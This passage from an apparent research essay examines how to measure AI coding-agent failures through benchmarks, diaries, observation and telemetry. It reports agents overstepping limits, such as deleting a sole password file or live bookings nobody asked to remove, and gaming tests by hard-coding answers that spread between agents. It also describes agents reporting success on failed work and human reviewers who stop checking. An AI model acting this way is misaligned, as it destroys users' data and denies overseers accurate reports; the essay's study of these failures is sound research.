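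A test can also show that an agent deleted the bookings without showing how much harm the deletion caused. Crane's customers spent a Saturday on emergency paperwork, and that harm depended on the day of the week, the age of his last usable backup and what they could piece together from other records.

### Agents that exceed their task

The agent at PocketOS carried out a deletion that nobody had asked for. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call such behaviour "overeager" in *Overeager Coding Agents* and have built a benchmark for it. If the benchmark works, overreach can also be studied outside real workflows.

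In one scenario, a user casually asks the agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and the fifth looks like a leftover but is the only copy of the passwords for the live system. A careful agent deletes the rubbish and asks about the rest. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five. A benchmark that checked only whether the rubbish was gone would have counted this as a pass.

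The researchers define an overeager action as one that the request doesn't authorise, openly or by implication, and that either changes something or reads something sensitive. Each scenario contains traps, such as the password file. Before admitting a scenario, they run three scripted behaviours through it and record the set T of traps that each one sets off. The scenario must satisfy

T(cautious) ⊆ T(moderate) ⊆ T(overeager), with T(cautious) ≠ T(overeager)

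Under this rule, a careful agent sets off only some of the traps that a careless one would. Without it, the benchmark could fill up with scenarios that don't distinguish careful agents from careless ones.

The benchmark has 500 scenarios, and Qu and colleagues made about 7,500 runs with four agent products and six models. The choice of product affected overreach more than the choice of model. Sonnet 4.6 overreached in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code, with the approval step switched off, and in 1.1% of runs in OpenHands, which asks before continuing. These rates may be a little high. When people rechecked 50 runs, they found that the automatic judge had missed no overreach, but about a quarter of its flags were false positives, all in one type of scenario.

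A problem in building the benchmark further illustrates the need for fieldwork. The researchers' first prompts each stated what the agent was allowed to touch, so it had no limits to infer. They then ran 76 scenarios in Claude Code with and without that statement. Removing it raised the overeager rate from 0.0% to 17.1% with one model and from 3.9% to 15.8% with Sonnet 4.6. In the larger benchmark, where other features of the scenarios also varied, the effect for the first model shrank to 2.6 percentage points, so its usual size is uncertain.

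*Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) reports that three agent products made changes outside the user's request in 13, 54 and 24 of 128 tasks. When the researchers added a statement of what each task covered, none of the products made any such changes.

Overreach is among the failures that can be tested now. Ordinary knowledge of a job can be enough to anticipate it, without reports from the field. Qu and colleagues drew some of their scenarios from reported incidents to avoid relying on their own intuitions, but they also used published lists of security risks. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell and Harley, 2026) has 30 tasks in which an agent tests a client's computer systems for weaknesses and can reach its goal only by leaving the area the client has agreed to. Such testers normally work within an agreed boundary, so the situation that triggers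 overreach is a familiar part of the job. Claude Opus 4.8 was both more capable and more obedient than Sonnet 4.6 on this benchmark, scoring 10 points higher on hacking ability and 35.6 points higher on staying within bounds.

Observing real workplaces is still necessary for two reasons. First, Qu and colleagues can test only boundaries that someone can list before the run. They could include the payroll developer's spoken rule about Friday, but not a rule that everyone in the office knows and nobody has written down. Second, if one paragraph in the prompt can raise the rate of overreach from zero to 17%, researchers can't use a benchmark to forecast how often agents will overreach in an office until somebody has looked at how people there word their requests.

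### Cheating that spreads between agents

Companies increasingly run several agents that read and build on each other's work. Testing one agent alone misses failures that arise between agents, but such failures can be found without observing real deployments. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found one through 17 laboratory experiments with 20,111 agents.

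Each agent got a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade code that recognised the test and returned the expected answer. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail that test, or stop and report the fault. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

Seven percent of agents cheated when working alone. Vaid then gave agents a shared record of their teammates' submissions. The software labelled a submission "accepted" if its code passed the visible tests. Among agents that saw a cheating submission labelled "accepted", 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

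Rejecting a cheat did not always stop later agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who later saw the cheat in the record still cheated. A warning from an honest teammate worked well when the cheat had no label, with 20% of agents cheating. When the record showed that the cheat had already been accepted, 82% cheated despite the warning.

In the largest experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each, and let every agent see the code of six neighbours. Where honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheats grew from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

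Vaid rightly concludes that testing agents in isolation misses this kind of failure, but a bigger test would catch it. The other agents are software, so a designer can already put them in the container too. Vaid took the idea from social psychology experiments, which had shown that people break rules more readily after seeing others do so with approval, and not from an accident at a company. This failure is easier to recognise in the laboratory, where the grader knows that only a cheat passes the faulty test, because in a real office nobody knows in advance which tests are faulty.

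The experiments don't show how much this matters in real work. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. Agents cheated unprompted in a third of cases in the first round, but a follow-up experiment traced this to one sentence telling them that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Real teams of agents may or may not be given such a sentence. They may also use a model that doesn't respond to it. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time.

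It is also unclear whether the habit lasts. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, against 32% for agents that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. None of the agents in the large networks cheated when they moved on to a second problem. Vaid says future research should find out how often a first cheat arises in groups of agents that companies use.

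### Supervisors who stop looking

A benchmark designer can't reproduce the payroll developer, or the colleague who reviewed her patch, in a test container, so the failures that depend on them are the best candidates for a class that can be measured only in real workflows.

People can become less careful in reviewing agents' work as they gain experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) examined 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests on GitHub by 400 repeat reviewers. As the reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines of code. The typical pull request had not become smaller, and approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same period. The study interprets this as habituation under a growing workload.

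The reviewers may instead have learned, correctly, that they could trust these agents with this kind of change. The drop in comments is consistent with both explanations. Deciding between them would require tracking whether more of the approved code caused problems later, but the reported measures cover only approvals, comments and waiting times.

Approving an agent's actions is a separate task from reviewing its code, as *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out, and it may be the one that suffers more. The paper cites earlier research showing that people pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it, and watch automation less closely when they are busy with something else. Researchers know little about whether a developer who reads code carefully also reads the commands she approves. (Usage data on approvals and interruptions can help, and have problems of their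 own.)

The next person in the workflow may not check the agent's work either. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that agents had written for popular projects. Of these, 61% had no recorded review, and 59% of the rest had been reviewed only by other agents. That leaves about 16% of the total with a recorded review by a person. The share that people reviewed must be higher, because a maintainer can read a change without commenting on it.

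When people do review, they may be doing work that the author skipped. Developers interviewed or surveyed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reported that AI-assisted changes were larger and more numerous, and that authors took poor care of them. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers needed 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. The average increase is modest, but it may combine a few changes that were very hard to review with many easy ones.

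Bainbridge described lapsing supervision in 1983, so the trigger was foreseeable. But a patch looks the same whether or not its author read it, and an approved command looks the same whether or not anyone was looking at the screen. Lapsed supervision and unread changes show only in what people do, so both belong with the failures that can be measured only in the field.

Psychologists have measured inattention to automation in laboratories, and a researcher could do the same here by hiring developers, planting a harmful command among harmless ones, and counting how many approve it. The experiment would be worth running because it could show which warnings people notice and how a design affects their attention. But the participants would know they were being studied, and they wouldn't have months of harmless approvals behind them at their own desks. To find out how much attention people at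 the payroll company still pay, the researcher would have to study them there.

The other objection is that a language model could play the distracted supervisor, as one played the terse developer in SWE-INTERACT. This would help show what an agent does when nobody checks its work. But it couldn't measure how often supervisors approve work without reading it, because the designer would have to set that rate in the model's instructions.

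The payroll failure contains all three classes. A tester could already write a test for the conflict between the rule about Friday and the later request. Probably no one would have found the link between a trimmed username and a missing salary until payroll failed one Friday, but after that anyone could add a copy of the payroll program to the test. The company would have to measure whether the developer reads what she approves, and repeat the measurement whenever its agents, workload or staff change.

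## Diary studies and direct observation

A company can ask its developers in a diary study whether they read the commands they approve. The payroll developer would answer a few short questions many times during ordinary work, soon after approving commands. If the company asked her only once a year, she would have to average over thousands of approvals, and she would probably describe how careful she thinks she is. Psychologists have long studied daily life with diaries because people remember ordinary days poorly and researchers can rarely follow them around.

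### What prompts an entry and how researchers analyse it

Participants usually make the entries themselves, on a phone or computer, and the researcher decides what prompts them.

- **An event.** The developer makes an entry whenever a particular thing happens, such as throwing away an agent's work. This suits uncommon events. But if there is no entry, the researcher can't easily tell whether nothing happened or she forgot, a problem that an article in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, points out.
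- **A clock.** She answers at fixed times, such as five o'clock each day. A missing entry is obvious, but by evening she may have forgotten the details of the morning.
- **A random signal.** Her phone or computer prompts her at unpredictable moments, a design called the experience-sampling method. It comes close to Brunswik's representative design, because it samples moments of work as well as people. It interrupts her, though, and will usually miss anything rare.

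Diary entries have to be short or people stop making them. In *One Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of people who use several AI chatbots, participants spent four days making an entry each time they used a chatbot. They answered six quick questions on things like which model they had picked, and three more about their reasons. The researchers then used the entries in interviews to revisit particular choices. A researcher could combine a diary with the critical decision method in the same way, by picking a few entries and reconstructing what happened.

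Entries from one person tend to resemble each other, so researchers can't treat 20 entries from one developer like single entries from 20 developers. They usually fit a multilevel model, which separates lasting differences between people from changes within each person. For the share of commands that developer *i* approves unread on day *j*, a simple version is:

y_ij = a + u_i + b(x_ij − x̄_i) + c·x̄_i + e_ij

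Here x_ij is the number of meetings she has that day and x̄_i is her usual number. The term u_i covers whatever else makes her consistently different from her colleagues, and e_ij is the remaining variation for that day. The model estimates b, the effect of having more meetings than usual, separately from c, the difference between people who usually have many meetings and people who usually have few.

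A pattern across people can run in the opposite direction from the pattern within each person. Suppose Ana approves 10% of commands unread on days with two meetings and 20% on days with four. Ben approves 30% unread on days with no meetings and 40% on days with two. Each extra meeting adds five percentage points for both of them. But Ana averages three meetings and 15%, while Ben averages one meeting and 35%, so a survey that asked each of them once would suggest that people with more meetings are more careful. Only repeated entries from each person would show that both approve more commands unread on days with more meetings.

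### Whether people really keep the diary

In *Patient compliance with paper and electronic diaries* (2003), the psychologist Arthur Stone and his colleagues tested whether patients fill in diaries when they say they do. They asked people with chronic pain to record their pain at three set times a day for 21 days. Some patients got a paper diary in a binder that electronically logged its use, and others got an electronic diary that time-stamped each entry.

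Patients with paper diaries handed in cards for 90% of the set times, each supposedly filled in within 15 minutes of schedule. Records of when the binders were opened showed that patients had made only 11% of the entries on time. On 32% of days they did not open the binder, yet they claimed more than 90% of the entries for those days. Patients with electronic diaries made 94% of their entries on time.

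The electronic diary also had features designed to encourage compliance, so the experiment doesn't show that a screen alone would have made the difference. Some of the researchers worked for Invivodata, which supplied electronic diaries for clinical trials. Neither point much weakens the evidence against paper diaries, because the 11% came from the binders' own records.

An agent team would keep its diary in software, which makes it hard to fake the time of an entry. People would still skip entries, mostly when they are under pressure, which is also when they are likely to supervise an agent badly. Suppose the payroll developer reads 90% of the agent's commands at quiet moments and 20% during meetings. A researcher signals her to make an entry ten times in each condition, so the true average is 55%. If she answers nine of the signals at quiet moments and three of those during meetings, her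 diary will show an average of 72.5%.

Keeping a diary can also change the behaviour it records. A developer who has to report several times a day whether she read the agent's commands may start reading them. Experiments measuring this effect have had mixed results, and none involved agents. The company could check its session logs to see whether she took longer to approve commands once the diary began.

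### What the user knows and the software doesn't

A session log records what the developer typed, which may not be what she wanted. When the agent misreads her request, she may object, as developers did in the breakdowns that Tang and colleagues counted. But she may say nothing, delete the patch, and write the code herself in another window. The log then ends with the agent's report of success. A diary entry could record what she wanted, that she discarded the result, and that she no longer trusts the agent with this kind of job.

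Surveys suggest that much of the work done with agents doesn't show up in the code history. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study of what engineers' spending on AI tokens measures, found that much of their agent use produced understanding before it produced a commit (a saved change to the code), or produced no commit at all. When asked what value the week's tasks had created, 59% of respondents named "experiments and learning that have not yet brought tangible value". With only the code history, a researcher couldn't tell a useful experiment from a failure the engineer had abandoned.

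In the same survey, 55% of the 299 engineers who answered the relevant question had handled colleagues' material that they suspected was AI-generated, and it took a mean of 1.6 hours a week. They may have been wrong about some of it. The survey's question about hours saved or lost covered only the respondent's own tool, so an engineer could report saving time even if a colleague had lost just as much as a result. A diary kept only by the person who runs the agent would also miss the time colleagues lose.

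Loss of trust is difficult to study with occasional questionnaires. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (Vella and Blincoe, 2026), for example, surveyed professional engineers in October 2024 and April 2025, with 95 people completing both rounds. Of the participants, 82% reported spending less time writing code. They also described more work directing, checking and correcting AI, which Vella and Blincoe call "supervisory engineering work". Participants consistently thought they were more productive, but their experience of the work got worse, especially their concentration and mental load.

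Those findings describe how engineers felt their work had changed, but nobody measured their hours. The questionnaire also skipped to the end for anyone who wasn't currently using an AI assistant, so the results would have missed an engineer who lost trust in the assistant over the winter and stopped using it. Even for engineers who kept using it, two questionnaires six months apart are unlikely to identify the incident that changed someone's mind, whereas a daily diary might record it the day it happened.

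Diaries don't capture failures that nobody notices. On the Wednesday of the payroll failure, the developer would probably have written that the agent fixed the bug, cleaned up some old usernames, and caused no trouble. A randomly timed signal to write an entry during her meeting might have led her to admit that she had just approved four commands without reading them. The missing salaries would have appeared only on Friday, in the diary of the colleague who got the complaints, if he was keeping one.

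### The few diaries of people using agents

Published diary studies of agent users are still very rare. The clearest example is *Bespoke Visual Assistance* (2026), in which five blind or low-vision people with technical backgrounds used GitHub Copilot's coding agent to build phone tools that interpret images from the phone's camera, for example to help the owner find an Uber in the street. The participants built 37 tools over two phases of about a month each, with two people in the first phase and all five in the second.

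Whenever a participant finished a tool or gave up on it, they closed the pull request with a comment that served as a diary entry. It described the idea, how they had prompted the agent, what they changed later, anything unexpected the system did, and how well the tool worked. The researchers also held short check-in calls during each phase.

This design is clever because each closed pull request should have an entry, so a researcher can immediately see which entries are missing. It also collects explanations for abandoned work, which usually go unrecorded. But participants wrote their entries at the end of a job, when they might have forgotten its early problems. All five were also co-authors of the paper, and they were building tools for themselves, so no colleague inherited the results.

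In the nearest study outside programming, the researchers were also the participants. For *VisionClaw* (2026), four members of the research team wore smart glasses connected to an always-on agent while they commuted, cooked, shopped and worked in February and March 2026. Software logged every voice command, tool call and reply, so the record was closer to a set of session logs than a diary. The team chose this approach partly because the agent needed access to email, calendars and stored files, which would have been impractical to arrange with outsiders. That may be one reason so few studies of this kind exist.

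Researchers have done more of these studies of chatbots and earlier coding assistants than of agents, and the problems in their designs are useful warnings. *More than Decision Support* (2026) followed 25 patients for four weeks and collected 587 diary entries about their use of language models for health questions. Patients could mark a day "No consultation today", which distinguished days without use from forgotten entries. But they earned $1.50 for each entry about a consultation and nothing for a day without one, so they had a small incentive to consult a model or to report a consultation that hadn't happened.

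In *Dear Diary* (2024), Butler, Suh and colleagues ran a three-week diary study within a randomised trial of GitHub Copilot at a large software company, before Copilot worked as an agent. Each day, engineers rated their energy and productivity and described how they had used AI. By the end, engineers who used AI tools found them more useful and enjoyable than before, but their trust in the tools' code had not increased.

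The trial also shows how quickly the pool of participants shrinks. The researchers started from a list of 10,000 engineers, of whom 337 completed the first survey and 228 were willing and eligible to take part. Fewer than half of those, 106, followed their group's rules, completed the closing survey and made at least one diary entry, even though one entry in three weeks is a small request.

### Whether people can tell that AI helped them

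The best test of developers' self-reports is a trial whose measurements of AI are now mainly of historical interest. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers for METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. The developers listed 246 real tasks from projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI tools on each task. When they could, they mostly used the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

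The researchers measured the percentage change in completion time:

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

The developers predicted that AI would reduce the time they spent on tasks by 24%. After the study, they estimated that it had reduced it by 20%. The measured result was a 19% increase, with a confidence interval from about 2% to 39%. A task that would have taken an hour without AI took about 71 minutes with it, but a typical developer would have guessed 48.

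Self-reports are still useful, and the +19% rests on them too. Developers wrote down how long they had spent on each task, before and after a colleague reviewed it. They also recorded their screens, and the researchers labelled 143 hours of recordings, or 29% of the total working time. The developers were badly wrong when they compared their work with work they hadn't done. Someone can know that a task took 70 minutes and have little idea how long it would have taken without AI. Diary entries should therefore record what happened and leave out whether the agent helped.

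Starting in August 2025, METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, 57 developers, including ten from the first study, and more than 800 tasks. In the raw results, tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones, although both confidence intervals included zero. METR (2026) considers these figures unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI.

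Some developers refused to take part, and METR's cut in pay from $150 an hour to $50 probably contributed. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One finished none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden. METR thinks the true time saving is likely to be larger than it measured, since the missing people and tasks were probably the ones for which AI was most useful. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant in the first trial also admits to holding back important or daunting tasks to avoid doing them without AI.

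A diary study doesn't ask anyone to give up their tools, so it should have less trouble recruiting enthusiasts. But METR also found that developers who ran agents often worked on something else while they waited, and some found it hard to say how long a task had taken. Diary questions about minutes spent are therefore likely to produce bad data whenever several agents are running.

Meanwhile, people's estimates of AI's benefits have grown large. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much AI multiplied the value of their work were lower, ranging from 1.4 to 2 times depending on how METR asked. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they remembered the first trial.

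People who gave consistent answers could still be wrong. METR looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions about value. It could inspect public work from two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

### Watching people work

An observer can see things that a developer wouldn't think to write down. In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) watched 13 professionals share their screens for 45 minutes each while working with agents on tasks they chose. The developers explained their thinking aloud and then answered questions for half an hour. The researchers also surveyed 99 experienced developers.

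Huang and colleagues conclude that professionals don't "vibe code", which means trusting an agent's code without reviewing it carefully. All 13 professionals in the study kept some control over the agent, and nine checked every change it made. Two had plans of more than 70 steps but never let the agent carry out more than six at once. Eight said that agents might do more than they were asked to, such as creating extra files or installing unnecessary packages. One developer called it "not nice" when his agent changed a file while he was editing it.

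The survey results were largely consistent with this. Respondents liked agents for simple and repetitive work, but 15 of the 17 who mentioned business logic or specialised knowledge thought agents were unsuitable for work that involves it. Knowing that the payroll program finds people by their exact username is an example of such knowledge.

The headline conclusion is too strong for this evidence. Three of the 13 were working in unfamiliar areas and didn't necessarily read the agent's code, although they watched its decisions and tested the results. The others had picked the task, knew two researchers were watching, and had to keep explaining themselves, all of which would make most people more careful. The payroll developer would surely have read her four commands under those conditions. For the survey, the researchers emailed 4,141 GitHub users interested in AI projects and received 249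 responses, so the 99 they analysed may not be typical either.

Observation is better suited than a diary to showing how people divide up work with an agent, because people may not notice their own habits. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) summarises a study by Kumar and colleagues, who watched 19 developers use Cursor on 33 issues. Some handed over the whole issue at once, while others split it into smaller jobs and worked through them with the agent.

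Airlines have a more systematic way to observe ordinary work. In a line operations safety audit, a trained observer sits in a spare cockpit seat during scheduled flights. She records threats, such as bad weather or a confusing instruction from air traffic control, as well as the crew's errors and how the crew handled both. Most of these flights end safely, so she records errors that never lead to an accident report. Airlines also know how many flights were observed, so they can calculate how often errors occur.

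Much of the method is designed to keep crews' behaviour honest and observers' records consistent. Crews can refuse an observer. Observers leave names off the forms, and management and the pilots' union agree that nobody will be punished for what the observers write. Observers train on the same examples so that they code events the same way. A group that includes pilots then reviews the records and removes supposed errors that the airline's procedures allowed.

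An observer sitting with the payroll developer that Wednesday morning could have recorded two threats (her access to live records and the meeting) and then an error (the four commands she approved without reading), all without knowing about the missing salaries. Observing 20 developers for half a day each would cover about 500 approvals if each developer approves 50 commands a day. That is enough to study unread commands, if they are common, but too few to catch rare disasters.

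Pilots know the observer is there, and developers would too. Longer visits may help people relax, but an audit probably still makes supervision look better than it is. A high rate of unread approvals during an audit would therefore be convincing evidence of a problem, but a low rate would be much weaker evidence that supervision is good.

### A two-week diary for a team of 20

Suppose the payroll company has 20 developers who use agents, and wants to know how often they approve commands unread and how much of the agents' work they discard or redo. A diary could run for ten working days, with these entries:

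| What prompts the entry | Who answers | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| A random 1 in 25 of all approvals, or about two a day per developer | The developer who approved the command | Did you read all, some or none of it? What did you expect it to change? What else were you doing? |
| Someone discards, repairs or redoes an agent's work | Whoever did so, including reviewers and support staff | What were you trying to do? What did the agent do? What went wrong, and how serious was it? What did you do next? |
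| Five o'clock each day | Everyone | Is there anything you haven't reported? Did an agent's work that someone else passed on cost you time? (One click for "nothing today") |

The questions about failures follow *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of how people respond when agents violate their expectations. Its participants described failures from memory, and those who had never experienced a type of failure had to imagine what they would do. Diary participants would answer the same questions about something that happened that day.

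The harness should show the first set of questions immediately after the developer approves a command, because she can forget a routine one within minutes. She should be able to answer in under 30 seconds or click "too busy". The researcher can use the session log to check whether developers mostly skipped questions about risky approvals. If the company pays for entries, it should pay the same for "nothing today" as for a report of a failure.

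Managers shouldn't see individual answers, because few people will admit to approving a command without reading it if the admission could come up in their next performance review. The airlines' rule against punishment exists for the same reason.

The schedule would produce about 400 prompts about approvals. If developers answer 80% of them, the company gets 320 answers, or 16 per person. These are worth less than 320 independent answers because each person's habits are fairly stable. With m answers from each of n people, and a correlation of ρ between answers from the same person, the effective sample size is:

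n_eff = nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0.2, which is only a guess until the company has data, the 320 answers carry as much information as 80 independent ones. A finding that developers approved 20% of commands unread would then have a margin of error of about nine percentage points. Running the diary for four weeks would raise the effective sample only to 89. Recruiting 40 developers for two weeks would raise it to 160 and reduce the margin to about six points. These figures assume the company wants to generalise to other developers. If it cares only about these 20, the extra weeks are more useful.

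If a diary entry is serious or puzzling, a researcher should interview the developer about it within a few days, with the session log open. A trained observer could also sit with a handful of developers for half a day each and compare what she saw with what they wrote.

To look for failures that nobody noticed, the company needs to check work that caused no complaints. A month after the diary ends, a developer who wasn't involved could examine 40 randomly chosen sessions with no reported problems, including any live records that the agent changed. If she found faults in four, the estimated fault rate for such sessions would be 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 24%. If she knew to check the payroll program, she might well find trimmed usernames that no longer matched it.

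Even if everyone filled in the forms honestly, the diary would provide little evidence about rare disasters, because 20 developers each running five sessions a day would produce only 1,000 sessions in two working weeks.

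## Telemetry

Telemetry can cover far more sessions than a diary. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) draws on about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people. If an agent destroyed data in one session out of 10,000, those records would contain about 40 cases, though recognising them would be difficult. Telemetry also covers the sessions where nothing went wrong, so it supplies the denominator for a failure rate, which interviews and complaints lack.

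### From an event to a rate

A harness can store every event with its time and its user. Part of the payroll developer's log might look like this:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:06:12 | Developer writes that nobody should touch employee records until Friday's pay run is finished |
| 10:41:03 | Developer writes "clean up the existing ones too" |
| 10:43:20 | Agent proposes a database command |
| 10:43:22 | Developer approves it |
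| 10:43:23 | Command finishes without an error |
| 10:44:05 | Agent reports that the job is done |

An agent's log consists mostly of its actions. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) counted 355,942 tool calls and 41,622 written replies in 5,851 sessions from the first release of SWE-chat, a public collection of volunteered coding sessions. Because the log records both, researchers can check an agent's account of its work against what it did.

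Anyone analyzing telemetry first has to join the events into sessions. Anthropic can do this for Claude Code because it runs the product. It can't do this reliably for its public API, through which other companies' agents call its models, because each request arrives separately. Joining a session to later edits is harder still. SWE-chat's volunteers use a tool called Entire, which stores each session log with the commit it led to. But sessions and commits don't always correspond one to one, and Baumann and colleagues could match code to sessions unambiguously in only 47.7% of cases.

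Some findings need no interpretation, such as the two seconds between the agent's proposal and the developer's approval. Others depend on meaning, so researchers have a language model read the session and label it. Two SWE-chat researchers independently sorted 90 prompts into corrections, rejections, failure reports and ordinary requests, and they agreed on 89%. The model they chose for the full dataset, partly because it was cheap, matched the agreed human labels on 67% of prompts, or 79% when it only had to decide whether the user was pushing back. The finding that users interrupt or push back on half of their prompts depends on the model's labels.

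Labelling errors do the most damage when the failure is rare. Suppose a share p of sessions contain a destructive action, the model detects a share s of those, and it wrongly flags a share f of the harmless ones. Then:

share flagged = p·s + (1 − p)·f

If p is 0.1%, s is 90% and f is 1%, the model flags about 1.09% of sessions. That is more than ten times the true rate, and only one flag in 12 is correct. A person could remove the false flags by reading the flagged sessions, if the company's privacy rules allow it.

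Anthropic's researchers mostly can't read customers' conversations. They use a tool called Anthropic Insights, formerly Clio, in which a model condenses conversations into general descriptions and groups similar ones together. Researchers see the groups, but the tool leaves out any that come from too few customers. Leaving these out protects customers, because a description of an unusual job could identify the company, but it would also hide a failure that happened at only one company. SWE-chat instead publishes the text of its conversations with names and passwords removed. Anyone can check how a conversation was labeled, but the dataset covers only developers who are willing to work in public.

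The last step is to choose a denominator, such as pull requests or contributors. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined how often people review pull requests in the public AI projects of 224 organisations. People reviewed a smaller share of AI-written pull requests than of others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. A simple count gives prolific contributors more influence, and some contributors, whom the paper calls "fleet operators", got human reviews on fewer than 30% of their pull requests. Weighting the results by contributor removed the gap. The unweighted figure is better for estimating how much code goes unreviewed, and the weighted figure is better for estimating how reviewers treat a typical contributor.

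### Skilled monitoring or fading attention

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) contains the most detailed published telemetry on how people supervise agents. One of its two data sources is Claude Code's records, which follow a job from start to finish but cover only one product, used mainly for programming. The other is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the public API, nearly half of them for software engineering. This sample covers thousands of customers' agents, but only one action at a time.

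Claude labelled the API sample, classifying 80% of the calls as coming from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, 73% as having a person involved in some way, and 0.8% as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic treats the figures for human involvement as upper limits because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. Anthropic also suspects that many of the riskiest calls were security tests rather than real work.

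The 0.8% is a share of actions, and a job contains many actions, so a much larger share of jobs could include an irreversible one. In the June data, a typical Claude Code session had about four turns (a user's prompt and everything the agent does in response), with about ten actions in each. If 0.8% of those 40 actions were irreversible and they fell at random, 27% of sessions would contain at least one (1 − 0.992⁴⁰). The true share is probably lower, because irreversible actions tend to cluster in certain jobs. The 0.8% also comes from other companies' agents, so the rate for Claude Code may differ. Some of the labels may also be wrong. If Claude mislabeled even 0.5% of reversible actions as irreversible, those mistakes would make up more than half of the 0.8%.

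"Irreversible" and "harmful" also mean different things. The payroll edit would probably count as reversible, because anyone who knew about it could have restored the line breaks before Friday.

In the Claude Code records, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around ten sessions. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the median stayed at about 45 seconds.

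Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop checking each action in advance and instead watch the agent work, stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, and it would be sensible when the agent's mistakes are easy to undo.

The same figures also fit a less reassuring explanation, in which developers get tired of clicking "approve", turn approvals off and do something else. They check back occasionally and stop the agent if it is stuck or doing something odd. The programmer Simon Willison writes that "Confirmation fatigue is real". Anthropic's breakdown of why people interrupt is consistent with either explanation. In 32% of cases they wanted to supply missing context or a correction, but in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% they had already got enough help.

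Longer turns alone could explain the rise in interruptions. In the June data, a prompt led to about 5 actions when Claude rated the user a novice at the task and about 12 when it rated the user an expert. If both groups interrupted after 1% of actions, novices would interrupt about 5% of turns (1 − 0.99⁵) and experts about 11% (1 − 0.99¹²), with neither group paying closer attention. This check is rough because the rating measures skill at the task, while the February study measured experience with Claude Code. The people who reach 750 sessions are also those who liked the product enough to keep using it, so the trend across users may not show how individuals change. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks and that the default settings push new users towards manual approval.

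More data could separate the two explanations:

| Extra data | If people monitor skilfully | If attention fades |
|---|---|---|
| Interruptions per 1,000 actions, for the same user over time | Steady or rising | Falling |
| Time between a mistake and the interruption | Seconds | Minutes, often after a visible error |
| Actions that people interrupt | Mostly risky ones | Risky and harmless ones alike |
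| Answers to a random diary prompt during a long turn | Usually watching | Usually doing something else |
| Damage that turns up when someone checks random sessions later | About the same with and without manual approval, for similar jobs | More without manual approval |

Anthropic could calculate the first of these from records it already has. The next two would need reliable labels for mistakes and risk, and the last two need people outside the telemetry system.

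Even a simple comparison can differ between datasets. In the February study, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. In SWE-chat, which also consists mostly of Claude Code sessions, the agent asked in about 3% of turns and users interrupted in about 4.5%. SWE-chat's open-source volunteers may differ from Claude Code's other users, or the two teams may have counted stops differently.

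The June study also measured who makes the decisions. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. The payroll developer's session follows this pattern. She decided that the old usernames needed cleaning up, and the agent chose to do it in the live database. She approved this, but telemetry can't show whether she knew she was making a choice.

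### What a deleted line proves

If developers throw away an agent's code, that seems like good evidence that the agent failed. SWE-chat measures this by replaying every edit in a session and marking each line as the agent's or as already there. It then compares the result with the code that the developer committed:

coding efficiency = agent's lines in the commit / all lines the agent wrote

The figure was 44.3% in the April 2026 release, which had about 6,000 sessions, and 59.4% by September, when there were almost 18,000. Agents may have improved, but the sample also changed. The number of projects grew from 205 to 707, and Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 69%.

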